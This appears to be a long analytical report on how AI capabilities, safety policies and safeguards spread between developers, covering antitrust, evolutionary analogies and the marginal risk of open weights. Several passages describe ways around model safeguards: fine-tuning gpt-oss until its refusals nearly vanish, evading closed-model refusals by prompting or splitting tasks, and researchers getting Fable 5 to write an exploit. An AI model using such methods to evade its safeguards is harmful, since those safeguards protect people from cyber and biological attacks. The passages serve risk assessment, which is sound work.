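People have also carried safety methods between organisations. Geoffrey Irving worked on training language models from human feedback at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind, where he helped build Sparrow. He later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where he co-wrote O'Brien's paper on filtering.

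### Company safety policies

A frontier safety policy sets out how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
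|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the weights | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies are too similar to be twelve separate inventions. Some similarities, such as testing for help with biological weapons, could have arisen independently, since anyone listing the worst things an AI model might do would probably include it. Under Graebner's criterion of form, wording and the number of risk levels are better evidence of borrowing, because companies could easily have chosen differently. Anthropic uses the term "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon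 "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, as OpenAI's first policy did.

But this doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic. METR says on its website that it proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, before Anthropic published its own, and that it has since run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Some companies may have learned from METR directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies, and four more joined later. A company's policy could have come from a rival, from METR or from the Seoul promise, and most policies were probably influenced by all three.

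Not every company that made the commitment published a policy. Around the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral AI in France and the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not on either of METR's lists.

Chinese organisations have produced frameworks of their own. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by an industry association. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. It applies the same underlying idea as the American policies but uses different terms, which looks a little like stimulus diffusion. However, the two organisations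 could read every American policy in full, so they had much more than the bare idea to work from.

Copying the text of a policy is also much easier than carrying it out, which takes people who can run the tests and managers who will delay a valuable product when the results are bad. A copied policy may go out of date too. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so a company that had borrowed from the first would now be following rules that Anthropic has replaced.

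### Imitation or obedience to the same law

Since 2025, companies have had another reason to write similar policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

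Two companies that comply with the same legal requirements will produce similar documents even if neither has read the other's. This case is closest to common origin, because both documents are based on the text of the same law.

Publication dates help to separate the explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies by August 2024, before either set of rules existed, so compliance cannot explain why those three policies are alike. It could explain much of the similarity among policies from 2026. For those, an investigator could look for shared features that the law does not require. If a new policy uses the same four risk levels as a rival's, its developer probably read the rival's policy, because no law requires four levels.

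Legislators probably took the idea of a written framework with thresholds from the companies, several of which had already published one. A practice can therefore begin with one developer, become law, and then spread to competitors that would never have chosen to copy it. But a developer that does no business in California or Europe can ignore the law.

### Why safeguards spread less readily

A developer that copies a useful capability can sell it. When it copies a safeguard, many of the people who benefit are strangers, such as someone whose hospital does not suffer a cyberattack. We can put the decision in a simple formula. A profit-seeking developer will adopt a safeguard if

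fH + R > K

H is the harm the safeguard is expected to prevent, and f is the share of that harm the developer would otherwise bear through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. R is the extra profit from customers who want the safeguard. K is the safeguard's cost, including profit lost when customers leave for a less cautious rival.

Suppose a filter would prevent $100 million of expected harm and cost $10 million. If the developer would pay for 5% of the harm and would gain $2 million in sales, its own benefit is $7 million, so it will not build the filter, even though society would gain far more than the cost. It would change its mind if a stricter liability law doubled its share of the harm, or if somebody published a design that cut the cost to $6 million.

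Inventing usually costs more than copying, and by the same reasoning a company that depends on profit should spend less on inventing safeguards than on inventing capabilities. But it loses less by giving safeguards away. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, and Anthropic has released software that automates some of its alignment research for others to use on their own models. Secrecy therefore hinders the spread of safeguards less than the spread of capabilities, and a follower that lacks safeguards has often decided not to pay for them.

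Tests run by other developers reduce the work further. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. In summer 2026, Anthropic put models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, through the same simulations of agents behaving badly (Anthropic, 2026). A developer can learn about a fault in its model this way without having looked for it, although it still has to fix it.

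Some safeguards have commercial value. Training from human feedback made models more pleasant to use, and it spread to nearly every developer. Businesses also want agents that a malicious web page can't take over, because a hijacked agent would harm the business itself. Security for the weights protects the developer's own property, and it appears in 11 of the 12 policies that METR compared. Only eight include conditions for halting development, which could cause a company to lose its lead.

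GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. It resisted hijacking, which harms the customer, comparatively well, but did badly at refusing to help with cyberattacks, which harm other people. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one model, which CAISI compared with other Chinese models on hijacking but with American models on biology. A fairer test would measure both kinds of safeguard in the same twenty or thirty models. If the incentive matters as much as the formula suggests, followers should be closer to the leaders on safeguards that protect customers than on those that protect other people.

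Reputation can also give a company a reason to protect strangers. A hospital or a bank may prefer a supplier whose models have not been in the news for helping criminals. This incentive is stronger for a hosted service, whose owner everyone knows, than for an open model that a criminal runs in private. But refusals can also drive away customers, including security staff who need to test their own systems.

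### Antitrust law and cooperation between rivals

Companies that fear losing customers to less careful rivals could all agree to adopt the same costly safeguard at once. But antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and a promise to hold back a product closely resembles the kind it forbids.

The antitrust problem became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow AI development together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Three days later, *OpenAI,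 Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, hoping to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that it also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.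 The staff meant this as a reason for governments to act, but the subscribers present it as an early sign of collusion.

The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their suit concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of safety methods. A company that publishes a paper on filtering makes no agreement with anyone, and its rivals can use or ignore it. Private exchanges, such as one company warning another about a new jailbreak, are less clear-cut but still very different from a promise to delay a product. Cautious lawyers may still advise against all such exchanges while the case is open.

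Many people distrust the request for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse, though it also proposes a way to organise safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration regards it as an attempt to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies have often used safety standards to exclude smaller ones. The two sides may also have different requests in mind. Amodei wrote about a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

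The companies may not need new legislation to work together on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this than the debate suggests. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts, and most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan.

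One of the experts saw a deeper problem in antitrust law, under which courts normally ask whether an agreement harms competition. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would make buildings less safe. If judges treat AI the same way, the companies could not justify a joint slowdown by its benefits to the public, however large. A law requiring every developer to adopt the safeguard would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another.

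## Where comparisons with biological evolution mislead

People who write about the spread of AI often borrow terms from biology. They treat model families as species, and fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, as mutation. They compare distillation to gene transfer, and open-weight release to a disease outbreak. Each comparison is partly right but also suggests a false prediction.

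| Comparison | What it gets right | What it wrongly predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model families are species | Models inherit weights and design from an ancestor | A useful ability will stay in the family where it first appeared |
| Fine-tuning is mutation | Small changes build up over generations of models | Changes are random, so a model is more like its parent than its siblings |
| Distillation is gene transfer | Abilities pass sideways between separate lines | The receiver gets an exact copy, with whatever was attached to it |
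| Open weights are contagious | Copies multiply, and nobody can recall them all | Any developer exposed to a model can use it, and blocking copying between users will stop the spread |

Sahlins's contrast between animal species and cultures already counts against treating model families as species, since developers constantly borrow from outside their own family.

### Trees and networks of descent

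*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of how models descend from one another. It uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including any links to the models they were made from. In this data, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants. Developers made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, mostly as quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory. The other 128 all descend from just two of those 18.

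A family of models forms a tree when each model has one parent. A merged model has at least two, so Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their measurements of inheritance to keep the families as trees. This excluded few models, since merges are rare. But their data also lacks distillation between families, because it covers only fine-tuning, quantization, merging and adapters (small add-on sets of weights).

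Two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, scored within three points of each other on the AIME mathematics exam. A Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored more than 20 points below both. In mathematics, the shared teacher mattered more than the base model. A family tree based on weights would not show this, because it would put the two distilled models in separate families.

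We can check whether a tree is able to describe four models. Let Q₁ be the original Qwen model, Q₂ its student version, L₁ the original Llama model and L₂ its student version. We need a distance *d* for each pair, such as one calculated from the models' outputs, and then we add the distances in three ways:

d(Q₁, Q₂) + d(L₁, L₂)

d(Q₁, L₁) + d(Q₂, L₂)

d(Q₁, L₂) + d(Q₂, L₁)

If the distances fit a tree, the two largest sums are equal. The departure from a tree is

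δ = (largest − middle) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose each student is 4 units from its own original and 12 from the other family's, and the two originals are 10 apart. On a tree, the students would have to be 14 apart. The sums would be 8, 24 and 24, and δ would be 0. If learning from the same teacher has left the students only 8 apart, the sums are 8, 18 and 24, and δ is 0.375, which no tree can produce. Measurement error also raises δ, so an investigator would need to compare the result with families that had no teacher in common.

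Anthropologists find that some parts of a culture fit a family tree better than others. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reviews work on Pacific islands, where the languages had a "moderately tree-like" history. Neither the structure nor the decoration of canoes fit a tree, apparently because islanders could copy a neighbour's canoe more easily than a neighbour's language.

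### Bacteria also exchange genes

Biologists could reply that evolution doesn't form a simple tree either. Bacteria take up loose DNA from their surroundings, receive it from viruses, and pass it to one another by direct contact. This process, called horizontal gene transfer, can carry antibiotic resistance from one species to another.

In *Towards a unified science of cultural evolution*, Mesoudi, Whiten and Laland (2005) point out that genes often cross between lines in microbes and plants, in reply to critics who say that biological lines branch while cultural lines mix. They also cite a comparison in which the best cultural datasets fitted a branching tree as well as biological datasets did. Mixing alone therefore doesn't separate culture from biology, and Sahlins's contrast between branching and mixing works better for mammals than for bacteria.

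The comparison with bacteria works best for model merging, which combines the weights of different models and generally requires them to have a common ancestor. Bacteria likewise exchange many kinds of DNA more easily with close relatives.

Distillation is only loosely comparable to gene transfer. A transferred gene is a copy of the donor's DNA, so a biologist can find it in the recipient and compare the two sequences. In distillation, a student model learns to produce answers similar to the teacher's using its own weights, so no section of those weights matches the teacher's. An investigator who expected to find copied weights might wrongly clear a developer that had distilled a rival's model.

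Bacteria also tend to receive genes in packages. Many genes travel on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry resistance to several antibiotics at once. Similarly, a developer that downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals along with the abilities. But a developer that distils the model can choose to leave the refusals out, whereas a bacterium cannot choose which of a plasmid's genes it receives.

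### Inherited and borrowed customs in Africa

Even in human culture, borrowing does not always outweigh inheritance. Mesoudi and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Guglielmino and others examined 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies. Most of the traits, especially those concerning family and kinship, followed language groups, which suggests that societies had inherited them. A minority followed geographical closeness, as we would expect from borrowing. The natural environment alone explained none of them.

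A follow-up by Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), *Semes and Genes in Africa*, added genetic data for 36 peoples and distinguished the three traditional explanations for a shared custom, which are common origin, diffusion and independent invention. The researchers attributed a custom to common origin, or shared descent, if the peoples who shared it lived far apart but had similar genes or languages. They attributed it to diffusion, or borrowing, if the peoples were neighbours with different genes or languages. If the peoples were distant and unrelated, the likely explanation was independent invention, with each people adapting separately to similar conditions.

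| Best explanation | Customs, out of 109 |
|---|---|
| Shared descent | 20 |
| Borrowing | 12 |
| Separate adaptation | 4 |
| Undecided because the peoples were both close together and related | 9 |
| Undecided between two explanations | 29 |
| No explanation identified | 35 |

The origin of about two thirds of the customs remained unclear, even with genetic, linguistic and geographical evidence. Among the rest, the explanation depended strongly on the kind of custom. Shared descent explained ten customs of kinship, family and community, and borrowing explained only two. For house building, borrowing explained five and descent one, although neighbours may also build similar houses because they have the same materials available.

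Researchers still disagree about particular traits. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* reports that a 1995 study put belief in high gods among the traits most likely to be borrowed, while later work by Currie and Mace found that this belief changed relatively slowly.

Hewlett and colleagues attribute the persistence of family customs partly to children learning them early from their parents, and partly to the influence of the wider community. The nearest equivalents in AI are probably features that a developer fixes before initial training, such as the number of layers or the way a model divides text into tokens. Later developers usually keep these features because changing them may require a great deal of retraining. Changing a model's style of answering takes much less training.

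The African results are a poor guide to how much AI developers borrow overall. Most of the peoples studied had no modern communications when ethnographers described them, and Hewlett and colleagues consider borrowing far more important today. They also note that borrowing is especially fast when one source reaches many people at once, as a public model or published paper does.

### Barriers to borrowing

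Neighbours can stay different for centuries despite regular contact. The anthropologist William Durham proposed that "transmission isolating mechanisms" keep cultures distinct, much as barriers to interbreeding keep species distinct. Differences of language, hostility between groups and rules against marrying outsiders can all have this effect. Tehrani and Collard (2013), in *Do Transmission Isolating Mechanisms (TRIMS) influence cultural evolution?*, applied the idea to the textiles of Iranian tribal groups. In earlier work on Turkmen textiles, they had found that branching descent explained the patterns better than mixing did, a result that barriers between groups of weavers could produce.

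AI developers also put up barriers by keeping methods secret, hiding their models' reasoning and closing accounts that they suspect of distillation. But each of these usually blocks only one route, whereas a language barrier hinders many kinds of borrowing at once. For example, OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from its customers, but rivals could still learn from its announcement that reinforcement learning had worked.

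A developer can also remove its barrier in a day, as Moonshot did when it released K3's weights, whereas species that have lost the ability to interbreed almost never regain it.

The most capable models from different developers make similar mistakes. Whatever the reason, this suggests that secrecy and access limits have not made model families grow less alike over time in the way that separate breeding makes species diverge.

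### Changes that run in one direction

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata consists of labels for things such as the model's licence, languages and intended task. As expected, models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But the labels of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent's.

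Random mutation would produce the opposite result, making siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose each label has probability m of changing unpredictably when a developer fine-tunes a model. Parent and child will then match on a fraction 1 − m of their labels, but two siblings will match on only about (1 − m)², because either one may have changed. If m is 15%, parent and child match on 85% of labels and siblings on about 72%. If instead the same 15% of labels change in the same way in every child, parent and child still match on 85%, but siblings match on every label.

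The real data lie somewhere between these cases, but the finding implies that some labels change repeatedly in the same direction. Licences, the clearest example, changed in about 15% of 320,065 cases of inheritance. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes between them ran in one direction, generally from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include its terms. When developers replaced it, they most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which restricts use in this way. Some may have broken the original terms by doing so.

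The range of languages that developers listed for their models also narrowed, usually towards English. Model cards, the documents that describe a model and its risks, were about half as long for derived models as for their parent models. About 30% of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

That phrase suggests that some of the changes came from software that fills in standard text automatically. The labels also don't always reflect how the models behave. A new licence leaves the weights unchanged, and a model labelled as English-only may still answer well in French. Researchers would have to test parent and child models on the same questions to find out whether abilities and safeguards drift as the labels do.

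Mesoudi and colleagues question the common argument that culture differs from biology because inventors have goals and mutations do not. They argue that many inventions came from trial and error or as by-products of other work, and that biological change is not entirely free either, because a species' past limits which mutations are possible. In their view, evidence should decide how much intention matters.

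DeepSeek's work on R1 resembled biological evolution in some ways and differed in others. Its researchers chose their goal but didn't know which method would reach it, and several of their attempts failed. However, they could see why an attempt had failed, drop it and publish a warning to other developers. Biological evolution has no equivalent of this warning, and the same harmful mutation can keep occurring in a species indefinitely.

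### Contagion and the cost of copying

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak using R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. The outbreak shrinks if they can prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. If R is 3, preventing just over two thirds is enough.

That reasoning fails for a model on a public website. Even if a government blocked two thirds of the copying between users, everyone could still download the model from its developer's page. The comparison is more accurate if the developer deletes the original, because new users must then get the model from someone who already has a copy. Even then, a single popular website can supply thousands of people.

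A virus also makes its host's cells produce more of the virus, so the host needs no special equipment. Someone who receives K3's files can't run the model without a set of expensive chips. If 100 companies downloaded K3 and only ten could afford the chips, the number of downloads would overstate the number of working copies tenfold. The other 90 could be counted as immune, but only until chips became cheap enough for them to run the files they already had.

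Developers need more than access to an idea to use it. DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 is free to read, but using the method takes compute and a strong base model. A forecast based only on who has read the paper would predict far too many new reasoning models.

Contagion is a better comparison for subliminal learning, in which a developer's model picks up a trait without the developer knowing. Even then, most models are not susceptible, because the trait usually passes only between models with the same base model.

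### Whether culture evolves at all

In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), the historian Joseph Fracchia and the geneticist Richard Lewontin doubted that evolutionary language added anything to ordinary history. They argued that theories of social stages rest on arbitrary ideas of progress, and that Darwinian theories of cultural mutation and selection rely on much too simple a picture of how people acquire a culture.

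The complaint about stages applies to Sahlins and Service's idea of general evolution, but Mesoudi and colleagues also reject theories of fixed stages. They answer the broader complaint by pointing to results. One study built a family tree from the vocabulary of 75 Bantu languages, and the tree agreed with archaeological evidence for the spread of farming. Later work on the same peoples suggested that those who acquired cattle then began inheriting wealth through the father's line instead of the mother's. Researchers needed the tree to see how often this change had happened independently, which is a way to deal with Galton's problem.

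AI researchers could use trees for the same purpose. Suppose that 200 models on Hugging Face never refuse a request, and that one of them is the ancestor of 189 others. Developers may have removed the refusals only 11 times, with the 189 descendants inheriting the change. A researcher who counted 200 separate decisions would greatly exaggerate how many developers chose to remove them.

In *Culture does evolve*, the sociologist W. G. Runciman replied to Fracchia and Lewontin, arguing that evolutionary theory can combine general explanations with accounts of particular events, for cultures as well as for species. There is some evidence of general patterns. In *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, Currie and Mace (2014) compared sub-Saharan Africa with the islands of Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and found that the traits that changed faster in one region also tended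 to change faster in the other. This similarity would be unexpected if each society's history were entirely its own.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* finds little sign of consensus among supporters of the evolutionary approach about what evolves. The question is also hard to answer for AI, because weights, training methods and abilities can each have a different history, as they do in the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

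The most useful position for AI is Nettle's argument in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that cultural cases resemble genetic inheritance to very different degrees, which makes a single Darwinian theory of culture unlikely. Fine-tuned models are among the cases that resemble it most, because each one starts from an exact copy of its parent's weights, and biologists' methods work well on them. Published methods are among those that resemble it least. Explaining how reinforcement learning spread after o1 requires what Fracchia and Lewontin would have called history, including who read what, who already had the chips and what each laboratory had tried before.

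## What the distinction implies for open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the model at once. If it withholds the weights, others may still get a similar model later from somebody else. Marginal risk is the harm that publishing adds beyond what would have happened anyway. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the added harm may be small even when the total harm is large. But a rival that is catching up by copying may need the leader's help, so the marginal risk depends partly on whether the rival is copying or inventing independently.

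### Marginal risk as a test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its best-known form. It looked at seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, hacking and biological weapons, and asked how much open models add to the harm that people could already do with closed models or older technology. For example, an open model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia has the same description.

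Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An investigator names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The investigator then looks for evidence that open models increase that risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states what is uncertain or assumed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete.

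The method led to different conclusions for different harms. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding security flaws, because attackers had automated tools for this long before language models existed and there was no evidence they knew of that anyone had used an open model successfully for it. They judged the risk higher for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill produce them on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

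The low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would keep their better access to good tools, and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are less certain now that an open model, Kimi K3, has completed a simulated attack on a company network, so the same six steps might give a different result today.

Kapoor and colleagues also noted that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

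In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The report also compared open models with closed ones and with older technology. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

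### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI considered marginal risk when deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out two questions that the company asked. The first was whether attackers could train the larger model until it reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

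In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train a similar model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking puzzles from a set of 264.

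The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But on OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat the company's closed model o3 only once, by one point, and o3 was below the High level. The hacking training made little difference. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The comparison with other open models was closer. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. But on most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one other open model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added a small amount of risk.

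OpenAI's researchers gave extra training to their own model, gpt-oss, but not to its open rivals, which probably exaggerated its lead. However, an attacker with better data might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their results also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's precautions. The company had roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's initial training, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Reducing dangerous material seems to achieve much less than removing it, which is what O'Brien and colleagues did.

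OpenAI mostly compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download, so it did not need a forecast. A developer that argues somebody else will soon publish an equal model is making a forecast, and whether it comes true may depend on what the developer itself does.

### How much exposure a release adds

Suppose a developer's new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, and defenders need D months to fix the flaws it can find. If the developer publishes the weights today, the public is exposed for D months. If it withholds them and an equally capable open model arrives after T months, the public is exposed only for whatever remains of the D months. Publishing therefore adds T or D months of exposure, whichever is shorter.

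Nobody knows T in advance. If it averages m months, and the chance of an equal model arriving stays the same from month to month, the expected addition is

m(1 − e^(−D/m))

The table gives the result in months.

| Average wait for an equal open model | Defenders need 2 months | Defenders need 6 months | Defenders need 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 months | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
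| 12 months | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10.4 |

If someone else would release the same capability after four months on average, and preparing for it takes six months, publishing now adds an average of 3.1 months of exposure. The other 2.9 months would have happened anyway, so the argument that "someone else will release it" excuses only about half of the exposure.

The waits of five and 12 months are the expected lags of the inventor and the copier in the earlier two-rate example, once copying stops. Both followers start out four months behind. Suppose the leader withholds both the weights and customer access, so that nobody can distil the model. Publishing the weights instead would add 3.5 months of exposure if the only follower is the inventor, and 4.7 months if it is the copier. A developer that looked only at the four-month lag would estimate 3.1 months in both cases.

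The time defenders need to prepare matters at least as much as the route by which a capability spreads. If they need only two months, a rival's model will usually arrive after they are ready, so publishing causes most of the exposure. If they need 24 months and a rival's model arrives after four, publishing causes only a sixth of it. The marginal-risk argument is weakest for dangers that defenders can deal with quickly. But four extra months of help with biological weapons could do far more damage than 1.6 extra months of help with hacking.

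The formula probably underestimates the effect of publishing, because it allows a rival's model to arrive in the first few weeks, which is unlikely given how long training takes. If the rival's model always arrived after exactly four months, publishing would add four months of exposure to a problem that lasts six months.

It also assumes that defenders start work immediately in either case. If they wait until a dangerous model is public, they will need the full six months whenever it appears, so withholding the weights only postpones the danger.

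### When release decisions depend on one another

If two open-weight developers are both distilling the same closed model, its developer can delay them both by restricting access. Counting them as separate reasons to expect an open model that matches it soon therefore exaggerates how certain that release is. This is Galton's problem applied to forecasts.

Open models also help developers make new ones, as Moonshot's K2.5 did for Thinking Machines. If the next open model would start from the weights a developer is about to publish, that model's arrival doesn't show that publishing them is harmless.

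Developers can also use each other's expected releases as an excuse to publish. Three companies might finish equally dangerous models on the same day. Each expects another to publish within about four months, so each calculates that it will add only three months of exposure, and all three publish. Defenders then face six months of danger that they would have avoided if all three companies had waited until the defenders were ready.

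For the same reason, a government should make this calculation differently from a single company. Suppose one company has a dangerous model, and each of five rivals would take 20 months on average to publish an equal one. The first rival's model would arrive after four months on average, so the company would prevent 3.1 months of exposure by withholding its weights. If the company and one rival are American, a US ban on publishing would leave four rivals free to publish. The average wait would rise to five months, and the ban would prevent 3.5 months of exposure. An agreement that bound all six companies until defenders were ready would prevent exposure for the full six months that defenders need.

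In this example, the US ban achieves little more than the company could alone. It would achieve more if the four foreign rivals relied on American models, because then their rates would fall too. The case for national restrictions therefore depends partly on how much foreign developers copy, which is unclear from the public evidence.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases can gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release is a large step. If a company allows itself to publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points without breaking the rule. A fixed limit on danger, like OpenAI's High level, prevents this. A company could also compare its model with the open models of a year earlier, so that recent releases don't raise the baseline for the next one.

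### Closed models also leak

Kapoor and colleagues cautioned against assuming that a closed model is safe. Users can sometimes get around its refusals with prompts, break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, or train away its refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer can watch for misuse, but may not be able to tell whether someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program is a criminal or the program's author.

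If a closed model gives attackers a quarter as much help as an open one would, publishing adds only three quarters of the exposure in the table, or 2.3 months instead of 3.1. The share depends on how good the safeguards are, and the US government acted on that question in June 2026.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

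The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds with a marginal-risk argument. In the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same exploit. If so, switching off Fable did little to hinder an attacker looking for those particular flaws.

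That doesn't show what else the technique might have enabled. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. According to the company, CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

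The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) took the reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while other companies sold comparable capabilities. But the government may have lifted the order because it got what it wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the reversal to two weeks of work with the company to bring Fable into "alignment" with American interests.

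Anthropic shut off its model within hours and repaired the safeguards on every copy in under three weeks. Moonshot could not have done either with K3. For some users, the developer's inability to shut off a model is a reason to prefer open weights. A bank in Frankfurt that relied on Fable lost it overnight through no fault of its own, while a bank running its own copy of K3 would have kept working.

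Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, how easy it is to find, and how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. Every strong open model will lower this last score, because it adds to the tools attackers already have.

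### Evidence of misuse

Criminals use open models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

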